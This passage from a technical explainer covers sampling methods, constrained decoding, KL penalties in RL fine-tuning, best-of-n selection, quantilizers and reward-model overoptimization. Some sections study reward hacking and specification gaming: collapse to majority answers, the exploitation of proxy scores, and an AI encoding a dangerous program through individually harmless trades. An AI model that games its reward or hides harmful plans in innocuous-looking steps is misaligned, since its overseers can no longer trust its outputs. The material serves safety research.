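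Ji and colleagues instead estimate the look-ahead factor by trying eight continuations for each of eight candidates. They report that this runs up to about ten times faster than Metropolis–Hastings and gets a similar MATH500 score, 70.8 percent, with the same model.

Zhou and colleagues keep Metropolis–Hastings but regenerate the text from points where the model's uncertainty has just jumped, because restarting at a random point mostly rewrites details. On MATH500, they rewrote solutions 16 times from each position. The number of distinct final answers equaled 63 percent of the number of attempts after large jumps in uncertainty and 47 percent after small ones. In their runs with Qwen2.5-7B, the change raised accuracy on MATH500 from 67.4 to 71.9 percent.

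### Whether the samplers reach their target

Talwar, Nemeth and Moss (2026) argue in *A Critical Look at Power Sampling When Test-Time Sharpening LLMs* that none of the three basic approaches reaches the power distribution with a realistic amount of computation. The log-probabilities of competing texts differ by tens of nats, and raising the probabilities to the fourth power quadruples these differences. Metropolis–Hastings therefore accepts almost nothing but improvements and soon gets stuck. When a program estimates the look-ahead factor from a few continuations, the most probable one dominates the average.

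The parallel method has a similar problem. Talwar and colleagues ran it with 64 candidates, and after 64 tokens the weights were so unequal that only about eight candidates still counted. The texts that survived to the end had only six distinct beginnings among them.

Talwar and colleagues then tried a cruder method, not designed to follow the power distribution. It generates 16 texts at a low temperature and, every 64 tokens, keeps and copies the four most probable. On MATH500 it scored 70.0 percent with Qwen2.5-7B, against 70.6 percent for the parallel sampler, and the two tied at 76.9 percent with the instruction-tuned version. On GPQA the cruder method did worse than the parallel sampler, but generating 16 complete texts and choosing the one with the highest average log-probability per token matched or slightly beat it. They conclude that most of the benefit comes from selecting probable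 texts.

To test the power distribution itself as a target, they trained models to imitate it directly. The instruction-tuned Qwen model had the study's best scores, 78.4 percent on MATH500 and 41.0 percent on GPQA. Phi improved only slightly on MATH500 and not on GPQA, and the Qwen base model collapsed into very short answers.

The collapse follows from the target, because the power distribution magnifies the same advantage that short texts had in the case of the empty translations. Ten tokens with a probability of 0.5 each make a text about 4,700 times as probable as 300 tokens with a probability of 0.95 each. With α = 4, the ratio becomes about 5 × 10¹⁴. A short wrong answer made of moderately probable steps can thus be more probable than a careful solution whose every step was nearly certain. According to Talwar and colleagues, the earlier samplers avoid this problem only because they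 fail to reach their target.

Zhou and colleagues provide some contrary evidence. They compared their sampler with simple selection among complete samples, which could use at least as many tokens. Their sampler scored higher in all six comparisons when the selection was among ordinary samples, and in five of six when it was among low-temperature samples. This shows that their sampler searches better than choosing among independent drafts does, but a good search method can still fail to sample from the intended distribution.

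Even a perfect sampler would not help with every question. *Adaptive Power Sampling for LLM Reasoning* (Xiao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) proves that a small increase in α makes a correct answer more likely only if correct responses have a higher average log-probability than incorrect ones under the current sharpened distribution. In a test on 20 mathematics problems, one problem reached its best accuracy only at α = 16, while another was already at 100 percent at α = 2. Of the fixed values tested, α = 2 was the best compromise for these problems, ahead of the usual 4.

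### Allowing only valid tokens

Developers often need output that follows a strict format, such as a database query that another program will run. They commonly exclude, at each step, every token that would make a valid result impossible, then rescale the probabilities of the rest. This resembles nucleus sampling, except that the total probability of the permitted tokens can be arbitrarily small.

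Özgü, Wu and colleagues (2026) show the effect in *The Parser Already Knows* with strings of five binary digits. The grammar allows 00000 and any string that starts with 1, which makes 17 valid strings. If the model chooses every digit with equal probability, each valid string should appear 1/17 of the time. But under the step-by-step rule, half of the strings start with 0, and the rule then forces four more zeros, so 00000 appears half the time.

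The distortion can be far worse when the model gives the forced steps low probability. Suppose the model is equally likely to start with 0 or 1, but after an initial 0 it gives each further 0 a probability of only 0.01. Among valid strings sampled without the rule, 00000 would appear about once in 100 million. The step-by-step rule still produces it half the time, because after an initial 0 it allows only 0s. The rule doesn't take these improbable later steps into account when the model chooses the first digit, and it can't avoid them afterward.

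The ideal correction multiplies each token's weight by the probability that the model, generating without constraints after that token, would finish with a valid string. In the example with equal probabilities, this is 1/16 after a 0 and 1 after a 1, which restores the correct ratio of 1 to 16. Like the look-ahead factor in power sampling, this probability requires too much computation to calculate exactly for real text. Özgü and colleagues estimate it with a small model trained on 1,000 unconstrained completions for each grammar. The small model takes as input the next token and the state of the program that checks the format.

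The tests used Mistral-7B-Instruct with 14 grammars for short logical formulas. The KL divergence between the model's own distribution over valid strings and the distribution under the step-by-step rule ranged from 0.006 to 0.522 and averaged 0.16. The simpler version of the correction lowered the average to 0.04 and did better on 12 of the 14 grammars, without slowing generation. The results on four database queries were less consistent, and the uncorrected rule did best on one.

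These measurements probably understate the distortion, because Özgü and colleagues compared the distributions only on valid strings that appeared in 1,000 free samples from the model. A string like the 00000 that the model writes once in 100 million times would almost never appear in those samples, so the comparison would miss it even if the rule produced it half the time.

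## Add up the KL divergence over the whole output

A sampling rule changes how a finished model picks tokens, while further training changes the model itself. In both cases, the KL divergence measures how far the resulting policy π has moved from the base model p. It is the average log-ratio of the two probabilities over the sequences that π generates:

D = Σ π(x) × log (π(x)/p(x)), summed over all sequences x

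D is zero if the two policies are identical and positive otherwise.

The KL divergence depends on which policy's texts we average over. If we average over the texts from nucleus sampling, and it always keeps exactly 90 percent of the probability, each token has a log-ratio of log(1/0.9), or 0.105 nats, so D is 105 nats for texts of 1,000 tokens. If we average over the base model's texts instead, the divergence is infinite, because the base model sometimes writes tokens that nucleus sampling excludes. Researchers in reinforcement learning call the version that averages over π's texts the reverse KL divergence.

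### The chain rule for KL divergence

Like surprisal, the log-ratio adds up over steps, which gives a simple formula for the total:

1. Since π(x) and p(x) are both products of step probabilities, the log-ratio of the whole sequence is the sum of the log-ratios of its steps.
2. Take the average over sequences from π. Given the earlier steps, the average log-ratio of the next step is the KL divergence between the two policies' next-step distributions at that point. Call it Dₜ.
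3. The total is the expected sum of these step divergences:

D = average over sequences from π of (D₁ + D₂ + … + D_T)

*On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL* (Tang and Munos, 2025) gives this identity for outputs of varying length. The steps don't have to be independent.

No Dₜ is negative, so a later step can't cancel the divergence of an earlier one. But the total doesn't have to grow with length. Suppose the base model answers one cake request in a million with a ransom note, and a policy does so half the time but otherwise copies the base model exactly. The opening contributes 6.2 nats. Later tokens contribute nothing, because both models continue a ransom note the same way once it has begun, so D is 6.2 nats whether the note has 50 words or 5,000.

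### Evidence about which policy is acting

Suppose an observer sees a sequence x without knowing whether policy π or policy p produced it. By Bayes' rule, the observer should multiply the odds in favour of π by π(x)/p(x). The log of this ratio measures the sequence's evidence for π over p, and D is the average of that evidence over sequences produced by π.

Let the base model be the coin that lands heads with probability 0.75, and let the policy be a coin that lands heads with probability 0.78. Each head adds log(0.78/0.75) ≈ 0.0392 nats of evidence for the policy, and each tail removes about 0.1278 nats. When the flips come from the policy's coin, the average gain is 0.78 × 0.0392 − 0.22 × 0.1278, or about 0.0025 nats per flip.

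| Flips | Total KL divergence | Gap between expected head counts | Gap in standard deviations | Wrong guesses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.25 nats | 3 | 0.7 | 36% |
| 1,000 | 2.5 nats | 30 | 2.2 | 13% |
| 10,000 | 25 nats | 300 | 6.9 | 0.02% |

The last column applies to a watcher who always names the coin that makes the observed flips more probable. After 100 flips, the watcher does only a little better than guessing at random. After 10,000, the expected evidence of 25 nats corresponds to odds of about 50 billion to one, although no single flip changes the odds by more than 14 percent.

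For two coins this similar, the total divergence is roughly half the square of the gap in standard deviations, so the divergence grows in proportion to the number of flips while the gap grows only with the square root of that number.

### Kakutani's theorem

In 1948 the mathematician Shizuo Kakutani proved a theorem that covers the case where the flipping never stops. It compares two processes, each made of infinitely many independent steps, where the same outcomes are impossible under both at every step. Either the same events have probability zero under both processes, so no observation can rule out only one of them, or some event is certain under one process and has probability zero under the other. In the second case, someone who sees the entire sequence can identify the process without error.

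The product of the overlaps between the two distributions at each step determines which case applies. The overlap at a step is the sum of √(π × p) over the possible outcomes. The processes remain confusable if the infinite product stays above zero, and are fully distinguishable if it falls to zero. For the two coins, the overlap per flip is √(0.78 × 0.75) + √(0.22 × 0.25) = 0.99937. The product is 0.53 after 1,000 flips and 0.002 after 10,000, and it keeps falling towards zero.

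Any constant difference between the coins, however small, leads to the same result. The long-run share of heads separates these two, because it is 0.78 for one coin and 0.75 for the other.

A difference that shrinks fast enough can stay hidden forever. If the policy's coin lands heads with probability 0.75 + 0.03/t on flip t, the total divergence over infinitely many flips is only about 0.004 nats. If the difference is 0.03/√t, infinitely many flips would fully distinguish the two processes, but the total takes about 10⁴⁵⁰ flips to reach 2.5 nats. Being fully distinguishable over infinitely many flips therefore doesn't guarantee that anyone could tell two processes apart in practice.

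The theorem also assumes independent steps, which language models don't have. A policy could secretly toss a fair coin once, then use either the 0.75 coin or the 0.78 coin for the whole run. Half of its runs would come from the base model's own coin, so an observer could never completely separate the policy from the base model. Its total divergence would still grow without limit, at about half the previous rate. For language models, the chain rule holds exactly, while the theorem is only a guide to how steady differences accumulate.

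### The penalty in reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning from human feedback, developers collect people's preferences between answers, train a reward model to predict these preferences, and then train the language model to write answers that the reward model scores highly. They usually subtract a penalty for moving away from a reference policy. Brown, Wells and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularised Q-Learning*, give the adjusted reward for a complete answer y, which in the present notation is

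R(y) − β × log (π(y)/p(y))

The average of this over π's answers is the expected reward minus β times D. The penalty is meant to keep answers plausible and stop the policy from exploiting errors in the reward model.

Because the log-ratio is a sum over steps, a training program can apply the penalty token by token and add the reward model's score at the end. With β = 0.1, a token whose probability has risen from 0.3 to 0.6 gets a penalty of 0.069, and one whose probability has fallen from 0.4 to 0.2 gets a penalty of −0.069. On average, the penalty at every position is at least zero. Brown and colleagues point out that applying the penalty per token is equivalent to applying it to the complete answer, provided that later rewards count as much as earlier ones.

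In their setup, the reference policy has already had supervised fine-tuning (training on example answers). The penalty therefore measures the distance from that fine-tuned model, and it doesn't control the distance from the original base model.

A small average divergence per token can add up to a large one over a long output. A policy averages about 0.01 nats per token if, at every step, it faces two words that are equally likely under the base model and picks one of them 57 percent of the time. It has the same average if it makes such a choice with certainty once every 69 tokens and copies the base model everywhere else. At this rate, the total is 10 nats over 1,000 tokens and 1,000 nats over 100,000 tokens, a length within the range of current agents. For a watcher, those totals correspond to odds of about 22,000 to one and 10⁴³⁴ to one. With β = 0.05, the penalties would be 0.5 and 50,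 while the reward for a correct answer is often 1.

When the reward lies between 0 and 1, the penalty βD limits how far the best policy can diverge from the reference. A policy that stays at the reference has no penalty, so the best policy's penalty cannot exceed the reward it could gain by diverging, which is at most 1. D is therefore at most 1/β, which is 20 nats when β = 0.05 and 200 nats when β = 0.005. An optimiser may concentrate this divergence on a few unusual kinds of output or spread it over all outputs.

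### Summing and averaging over length

Some training programs add up the divergence over all tokens, as the formula for D requires. Others divide the sum by the number of tokens, T. *Distill Where the Student Goes* (2026) shows that a summed penalty with weight β acts like an averaged one with weight βT, because the sum is T times the average. If all outputs have the same length, the choice only rescales β, but if lengths vary, the two penalties favour different outputs.

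Take three invented answers, each with a log-ratio of 0.01 nats per token, and let β be 0.05.

| Answer | Reward | Total log-ratio | Reward after summed penalty | Reward after averaged penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, 500 tokens | 1 | 5 nats | 0.75 | 0.9995 |
| Correct, 5,000 tokens | 1 | 50 nats | −1.5 | 0.9995 |
| Wrong, 500 tokens | 0 | 5 nats | −0.25 | −0.0005 |

With the summed penalty, the long correct answer scores worse than the short wrong one. If a problem needs 5,000 tokens of reasoning, training with this penalty would push the policy towards stopping before it solves the problem. The averaged penalty removes this pressure, but it treats the two correct answers as equally close to the reference even though one has ten times the total divergence.

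An averaged KL penalty can still prevent some kinds of drift. In *Distill Where the Student Goes*, small models learned to answer questions in languages such as Thai and Korean using documents in English. The averaged penalty used a larger "teacher" model as the reference. With rewards alone, the share of answers in the right language sometimes fell by up to 27 percentage points during training, and the penalty prevented these drops.

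An averaged penalty limits the total if outputs have a maximum length, because D cannot exceed that length times the expected average divergence. This limit is loose when the maximum is large. Multiplying the average divergence by the mean length can also give the wrong total. Suppose half of a policy's outputs have 100 tokens with a divergence of 0.001 nats each, and the other half have 10,000 tokens with 0.01 nats each. The average over outputs is 0.0055 nats per token and the mean length is 5,050 tokens, which gives about 28 nats. The actual total is about 50 nats, because the longer outputs also diverge more per token.

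Padding can also hide divergence when it is averaged per token. If an answer has 50 nats of divergence over 500 tokens, the average is 0.1 nats per token. Adding 4,500 tokens that follow the reference distribution exactly lowers the average to 0.01 but leaves the total at 50.

### Why a decisive token is cheap to change

Even within a single output, a summed penalty is larger for a slight change throughout a long stretch of reasoning than for a reversed decision at the end. A shift of 0.01 nats per token over 1,000 tokens of reasoning adds 10 nats. Reversing one decision, so that the policy stops with probability 0.9 where the reference would stop with probability 0.1, adds only 1.8 nats.

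Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Two-Stage Decision-Sampling Hypothesis*, develop this into a theory of how models learn to check their own work. They divide an answer into attempts, each hundreds of tokens long, and decisions about whether to stop or try again. The penalty on an attempt grows with its length, while the penalty on a decision stays about constant. The reward for a correct result applies equally to both. They conclude that the penalty limits changes in how the model writes solutions but leaves it relatively free to learn when to reject one.

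To test the theory, Zhao and colleagues trained versions of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to multiply four-digit by five-digit numbers, then gave them problems of other sizes. On three-digit by six-digit problems, a version trained by reinforcement learning got 90 percent right, and a version trained on written examples of self-correction got 49 percent. On problems far from the training examples, the reinforcement learning version still rejected roughly half of its wrong answers, while the other rejected almost none. These results fit the idea that learning when to retry matters, but Zhao and colleagues didn't vary the KL penalty in this comparison, so it can't show that the penalty's uneven weight caused the difference.

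*Don't Peek at the Answer* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) argues that this unevenness can also do harm in training without an answer key. In such training, the model answers each question several times, and every answer that agrees with the majority earns a reward. The model can raise its reward by giving the final answer it already gives most often even more often, whether or not that answer is correct. In the paper's experiments, accuracy first improved and then collapsed, and the models ended up giving the same final answer to whole batches of different questions.

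The voting rule causes this collapse, and the penalty influences where the change happens. Ye and colleagues explain that changing the reasoning adds to the penalty at every position, while changing the final answer adds to it at only a few. They give no numbers for this argument, but their setting of β = 0.005 allows a rough estimate. Suppose the favoured answer has three tokens, each with a probability of 0.01 under the reference. Making all three nearly certain adds about 14 nats to the KL divergence, or 0.07 after multiplying by β, compared with a possible gain of 1 from the vote.

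Averaging wouldn't solve this problem, because it divides the penalty on the answer tokens by the length of the whole output. In a 3,000-token output, the same change would add a penalty of only 0.00002.

Ye and colleagues instead exclude the final answer's tokens from the updates, so the model can gain reward only by changing its reasoning. On Qwen2.5-7B, their complete method averaged 43.3 percent over nine tests, while majority voting averaged 41.4 percent even at its best checkpoint before the collapse. The complete method also changed the reward, so we can't attribute the difference to excluding the answer tokens alone.

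### Where training programs put the penalty

*A Comedy of Estimators* (Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2025) describes two places for the penalty. PPO, long the standard algorithm for training from human feedback, subtracts it from the reward. GRPO adds it to the loss, the quantity that the program reduces directly by adjusting the model's parameters. Zhao and colleagues say that GRPO's penalty is in the reward, but the formulas in the other papers support Shah and colleagues.

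The penalty's effect on length depends on whether it is part of the reward or the loss. In the reward, a large total penalty on a long output makes all the choices that led to it less likely, including the choice not to stop sooner. In the loss, the sampled text is usually treated as fixed, and each next-token distribution is moved closer to the reference. This leaves out how an early token affects the divergence of later ones. Tang and Munos show that such a loss gives at most part of the gradient of the total divergence, the direction in which the parameters should change to reduce it. The pressure towards short outputs therefore applies mainly to penalties in the reward.

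A program also has to estimate the divergence from samples, because there are far too many sequences to sum over. The simplest estimate, K1, is the log-ratio of the sampled token. Another popular estimate is K3:

K3 = r − 1 − log r, where r = p(token)/π(token)

Suppose the policy gives two tokens probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, and the reference gives them 0.3 and 0.7. K1 is 0.69 for the first token and −0.56 for the second, while K3 is 0.19 for both. Over tokens sampled from the policy, both estimates average to the true KL divergence of 0.19, but K3 varies much less.

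A correct estimate of the divergence can still produce an incorrect update. D is an average over π's own outputs, so changing π changes both the log-ratios and how often each output occurs. A program that puts the estimate in the loss and differentiates it on fixed samples misses the second effect. For K1, the remaining gradient averages to zero, so the intended penalty adds only noise. For K3, the result at each token is the gradient of the divergence from p to π instead of from π to p. Tang and Munos trace these errors to the published pseudocode for GRPO and to the open-source libraries TRL and Open Instruct.

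The direction of the KL penalty changes which policy training would reach. Suppose the reference gives two answers equal probability, their rewards are 1 and 0, and β is 0.1. The best policy gives the worse answer about once in 22,000 attempts with the intended penalty, but about once in 21 with the penalty in the opposite direction.

Shah and colleagues tested all four combinations of estimate and placement by training Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on mathematics problems.

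| Estimate and placement | Correct gradient for the total divergence | Training |
|---|---|---|
| K1 in the reward | Yes | Stable |
| K1 in the loss | No | Often unstable |
| K3 in the reward | No | Collapsed partly or completely |
| K3 in the loss | No | Stable |

The combination with the correct gradient also produced the best models. With β = 0.05, Qwen scored on average 6 percent higher on mathematics tests and 19 percent higher on college science questions, in relative terms, than it did with K3 in the loss. For Llama, the average gains were 16 percent on mathematics and 4 percent on science.

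Among the stable combinations, smaller values of β gave higher scores. Shah and colleagues tried values from 0.05 to 1 in this experiment. In a second experiment, they used 0.005 and took answers from older copies of the model, as is common in large training runs, and the penalty helped keep training stable. DAPO, a widely used 2025 recipe for training reasoning models, omits the KL term.

Developers can also weaken the penalty by periodically replacing the reference with the current policy. Shah and colleagues cite earlier work in which such resets closed the performance gap between training with and without a penalty. But after a reset, the penalty measures only the movement since that reset, and the divergence from the original policy can exceed the sum of the divergences measured between resets. For example, moving a coin's probability of heads from 0.75 to 0.78 produces a divergence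 of 0.0025 nats per flip, and moving it from 0.78 to 0.81 produces 0.0027. The divergence between the final coin and the first is 0.0102 nats per flip, about twice the sum.

### Measurements on trained models

Measurements suggest that reinforcement learning substantially changes a model's next-token distribution at only a small share of positions. *Sparse but Critical* (2026) compares these distributions before and after training with two recipes, DAPO and SimpleRL, on competition mathematics and graduate-level science questions. At most positions the distributions were almost identical. The large shifts occurred mainly where the base model was uncertain, although with DAPO they were spread over a wider range of uncertainty. Even where the shifts were large, most of the tokens the trained model preferred had already ranked high in the base model.

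The study measures each shift by the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which compares both distributions with their average and can't exceed 0.69 nats. This can't be converted exactly to KL divergence, but a value above 0.1, the threshold for a large shift, implies a KL divergence of at least 0.02 nats at that token. If one token in 100 crossed the threshold in a 20,000-token answer, those 200 tokens alone would add at least 4 nats to the answer's KL divergence. The total could be far higher, since KL divergence has no maximum.

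*Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (2025) compares two versions of Qwen3-14B trained on mathematics problems, one by reinforcement learning and the other on written solutions. The reinforcement learning version had a clearly lower KL divergence from the original model across several kinds of task. On mathematics, the words it shifted most included ones that direct an argument, such as "But" and "So", while the other version also shifted many words unrelated to the task.

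A lower divergence per token doesn't guarantee a lower total, because training can also change how much a model writes. A policy with a divergence of 0.002 nats per token and 20,000-token answers has a total of 40 nats, while one with 0.01 nats per token and 2,000-token answers has a total of 20.

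## What a given total divergence allows a policy to do

A total KL divergence of 10 or 20 nats is hard to interpret without p(A), the probability that the base model's output belongs to a plan A. Together, the two values limit how often a policy can carry out that plan.

### The cost of making a plan certain

A policy that always carries out A has a divergence of at least −ln p(A) nats. One policy attains this minimum by sampling from the base model and discarding every output that isn't in A. This divides the probability of each remaining output by p(A), so the log-ratio is −ln p(A) for all of them, and so is its average, D.

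A policy that always carries out A must have a total divergence D of at least −ln p(A). We can show this by adding a first step to every sequence that records whether the sequence is in A. By the chain rule, D is the divergence at this step plus the expected divergence afterwards. The first part is −ln p(A), and the second can't be negative.

Making a one-in-a-million plan certain therefore requires a total divergence of 13.8 nats, however long the output is. This averages 0.014 nats per token over 1,000 tokens and 0.00014 over 100,000. For the review with 80 kinder wordings, p(A) is 8 × 10⁻²⁵ and the required divergence is 55.5 nats, which equals the 80 bits calculated earlier.

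The lowest-divergence policy changes each token's probability according to how much that token raises or lowers the base model's chance of ending up in A. If one token determines whether the text ends up in A, as the opening of a ransom note does, nearly all the divergence occurs at that token.

### Making a plan likely

A policy that carries out A only some of the time needs less divergence. Let a = π(A) be the probability that the policy carries out A.

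1. The divergence at the imaginary first step is a ln(a/p(A)) + (1 − a) ln((1 − a)/(1 − p(A))), and D is at least this large.
2. Rearranged, this equals a ln(1/p(A)) + (1 − a) ln(1/(1 − p(A))) − h(a), where h(a) is the entropy of a choice between two options with probabilities a and 1 − a.
3. The middle term is never negative, and h(a) is at most ln 2. So D is at least a ln(1/p(A)) − ln 2.

Solving for a gives the limit:

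π(A) ≤ (D + ln 2) / ln(1/p(A))

With D = 10 nats, a policy can carry out a one-in-a-billion plan at most (10 + 0.69)/20.7, or 52 percent, of the time. A policy can come very close to this limit, because 9.7 nats are enough to carry out such a plan half the time. The table gives the smallest divergence, in nats, for several cases.

| Base probability of the plan | 1% of outputs | 10% of outputs | 50% of outputs | Every output |
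|---|---|---|---|---|
| One in 1,000 | 0.01 | 0.37 | 2.8 | 6.9 |
| One in a million | 0.08 | 1.1 | 6.2 | 13.8 |
| One in a billion | 0.15 | 1.7 | 9.7 | 20.7 |
| 8 × 10⁻²⁵ (the review) | 0.50 | 5.2 | 27 | 55.5 |

A policy can occasionally use a rare plan while diverging very little from the base model. For example, a policy that carries out a one-in-a-billion plan in 1 percent of its outputs does so ten million times as often as the base model, with a divergence of 0.15 nats.

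In training with a KL penalty, the weight β determines how much divergence is worthwhile. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) shows that the best policy gives each sequence its base probability times e^(R/β), where R is the sequence's reward, rescaled so that the probabilities sum to 1. The reward takes the place of evidence in Bayes' rule. If outputs in A earn 1 and all others earn 0, the odds of A rise by a factor of e^(1/β).

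For β = 0.1, the factor is about 22,000, and the best policy carries out a one-in-a-million plan 2 percent of the time. For β = 0.05, the factor is 485 million, and the best policy carries out the same plan 99.8 percent of the time and a one-in-a-billion plan 33 percent of the time. As a rule of thumb, a plan becomes likely once 1/β exceeds −ln p(A). If the program uses β = 0.05 but averages the penalty over 1,000 tokens instead of summing it, 1/β is effectively 20,000, and almost any plan can become likely.

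Training may produce a policy much worse than the best one, because reinforcement learning can only strengthen outputs that it samples. A training run that samples ten million answers will probably never sample a one-in-a-billion plan, unless partial versions of the plan also score well.

### Choosing the best of n drafts

Developers can also raise the reward without changing the model by sampling n drafts and keeping the one with the highest score. We can find the divergence of this method by giving every possible draft a percentile u between 0 and 1 according to its score. For a single draft from the base model, all values of u are equally likely.

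1. The best of n drafts has a percentile below u only if all n drafts do, which has probability uⁿ. The probability density at u is therefore n × uⁿ⁻¹, compared with 1 for a single draft.
2. The log-ratio at u is ln n + (n − 1) ln u.
3. Averaged over the drafts that win, ln u is −1/n. So D = ln n − (n − 1)/n.

The formula gives 0.19 nats for two drafts, 3.6 for 100 and 5.9 for 1,000. *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) points out that many papers treated this formula as exact when it is only an upper bound. In the paper's example, a model gives two outputs equal probability and one of them scores higher. As n grows, choosing the best of n makes the higher-scoring output nearly certain. D never exceeds ln 2, or 0.69 nats, but the formula grows without limit.

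The formula is nearly exact if the n drafts almost never repeat an output and no two outputs have the same score. Long texts usually meet the first condition, but they fail the second if the score only separates right answers from wrong ones. In that case D is at most −ln p, where p is the base model's chance of a right answer, however many drafts there are. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (Mroueh, 2024) proves the upper bound under weaker assumptions.

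Selection among n drafts also has a stricter limit. It can make a plan at most n times as probable, because the plan must appear among the drafts to be chosen.

### Quantilizers

*New paper* (2015), from the AI safety institute MIRI, describes an agent design built around this stricter kind of limit. Jessica Taylor, a MIRI researcher, proposed the design and named it a quantilizer. It ranks the actions in a base distribution by expected utility and picks at random from the top fraction q, keeping their relative probabilities. The base distribution could represent how likely a person is to take each action. With q = 1 the quantilizer imitates the base distribution, and as q approaches 0 it becomes an ordinary maximiser.

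Carey (2019) proves in *How useful is quantilization for mitigating specification-gaming?* that quantilization makes no action more than 1/q times as probable as it is in the base distribution. If some actions have a harmful side effect that the utility function leaves out, the expected harm is therefore at most 1/q times that of the base distribution, or 10 times for q = 0.1 and 100 times for q = 0.01. This bound holds even if the designer doesn't know what the harm is.

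A quantilizer makes a set of probability q certain, so its divergence is ln(1/q). A general policy with the same divergence can do far more with one rare plan:

| Policy | Total divergence | Highest probability of a one-in-a-billion plan |
|---|---|---|
| Best of 100 drafts | at most 3.6 nats | 1 in 10 million |
| Quantilizer with q = 0.01 | 4.6 nats | 1 in 10 million |
| Any policy with this divergence | 4.6 nats | about 25% |

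KL divergence is an average of log-ratios, so a limit on it can still allow a huge ratio for one plan. The other two methods cap the ratio for each output.

The cap of 1/q applies to whatever counts as one action. If the quantilizer ranks complete plans, a harmful plan becomes at most 1/q times as probable. If it ranks the options anew at each of T steps, the factor can reach (1/q)^T. With q = 0.5, a quantilizer that ranks kinder wording higher would pick the kinder option at all 80 places in the review, making the uniformly kind review 2⁸⁰ (about 10²⁴) times as probable.

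In an example from discussions of quantilizers, an AI system buys or sells one share every minute, and both are equally likely under the base distribution. Another computer records each decision as a 0 or a 1 and, after a million decisions, runs the file as a program. Each decision is at most twice as probable as it was under the base distribution, but the million decisions together could encode a dangerous program.

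*Quantilal control for finite MDPs* gives an efficient algorithm for quantilizing over many steps, but it generalises a version for repeated games that assumes the costs are independent. That assumption fails in the trading example, where all the harm comes from the combination of decisions. A program can avoid the assumption by sampling, say, 1,000 complete plans and choosing at random among the ten best. This becomes impractical for very small q, since it needs at least 1/q samples.

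MIRI notes that quantilizers also depend heavily on the choice of base distribution and do badly when ordinary actions tend to have very high or very low expected utility. According to Carey, their guarantee is useful if the score overestimates how good an action is, but if the score can underestimate without limit, pure imitation has the best guarantee.

Carey also ran small experiments in three environments where the score was a poor guide to the real goal. One rewarded a simulated robot for leaning forward when the goal was to hop forward, and the reinforcement learning agent leaned until it fell over. Quantilizers achieved more of the real goal than reinforcement learning in all three environments. But a quantilizer clearly beat plain imitation only in the hopping task, with q = 0.01, and quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation in the other two.

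### When the score contains errors

A policy with a given divergence can increase the probability of good plans or of plans that merely score well. Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured the difference in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). They used a "gold" reward model in place of human judges to label the training data for a second reward model, the proxy. They then optimised language models for the proxy's score. As the divergence grew, the gold score first rose and later fell.

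For reinforcement learning, the gold score followed this curve:

gain in gold score = d × (a − b ln d), with d = √D

Here a and b are constants that depend on the reward model's size and training data. Whatever their values, the gold score falls back to its starting value at e² (about 7.4) times the divergence at which it peaks. If it peaks at 20 nats, the whole improvement is gone by about 148 nats.

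Reinforcement learning took more divergence than best-of-n, both to improve the gold score and to damage it. A KL penalty raised the proxy score at a given divergence but made no measurable difference to the gold score. In that setup, developers could therefore have done as well by stopping training early.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the same curve fits methods that learn from human comparisons without a separate reward model, with GPT-4's judgements in place of the gold score. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) also accounts for the amount of training data, and finds that performance grows roughly as the square root of the divergence budget or of log M, whichever is smaller, where M is the number of comparisons. Multiplying the comparisons by ten therefore extends the useful budget only by a fixed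 amount. The formula explained at least 97 percent of the variation in tests with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion.

The square root has a theoretical basis. Mroueh proves that if the reward under the base model has tails no heavier than a normal distribution's, the average reward can rise by at most σ√(2D), where σ describes the spread of the rewards. A divergence of ten nats therefore allows a rise of at most about 4.5σ, whatever the training algorithm.

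When rewards have heavier tails, limiting KL divergence may not limit the average reward. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) studies rewards whose probability of exceeding x falls more slowly than any exponential function as x grows. It proves that policies can then have arbitrarily high average reward with divergence arbitrarily close to zero.

Suppose a reward above x has probability 1/x² under the base model. Rewards above 1,000 then occur once in a million outputs and average 2,000. A policy that produces them 1 percent of the time raises the average reward by about 20, with a divergence of 0.08 nats, as in the table above. Rewards above a million average two million, so a policy that produces them once in 100,000 outputs gains the same 20 points with a divergence of only 0.00015 nats. With a light tail, such as a probability of e⁻ˣ, producing higher rewards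 less often doesn't reduce the divergence, and a gain of 20 requires about 20 nats.

If the extreme rewards are errors in the score, the policy becomes no more useful than the base model, because nearly all its outputs are the same as before. But Kwa and colleagues prove that relaxing the penalty raises real quality without limit if real quality has no upper limit and the errors are light-tailed and independent of it. They doubt that the errors are independent in practice.

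They found little sign of heavy tails in two open reward models of the time. They also searched for sequences to which one of the models, Starling 7B-alpha, gave extreme rewards. The best sequence scored only 1.9 points above the average and had a log-probability of about −1,340 nats. Using it 1 percent of the time would add 13 nats of divergence and raise the average reward by about 0.02. A bounded reward, such as 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, rules out this failure.

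Researchers have since looked for penalties that also handle heavy tails. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) replaces KL divergence with Rényi divergence, which gives more weight to large probability ratios, and proves that a fixed limit on the divergence then limits the reward for a broad class of heavy tails. In the example with 1/x², one version of this divergence is 4.6 nats for both policies, compared with KL divergences of 0.08 and 0.00015. *Online KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation under Misspecification* (2026) proves guarantees for KL penalties with light-tailed noise and leaves the heavy-tailed case open.

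### When the base model only imitates the people one trusts

All these limits are relative to the base model, but developers usually care about how the policy compares with the people that model imitates. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) shows that a policy can stay close to an imitation of trusted people and still do things they would never do.

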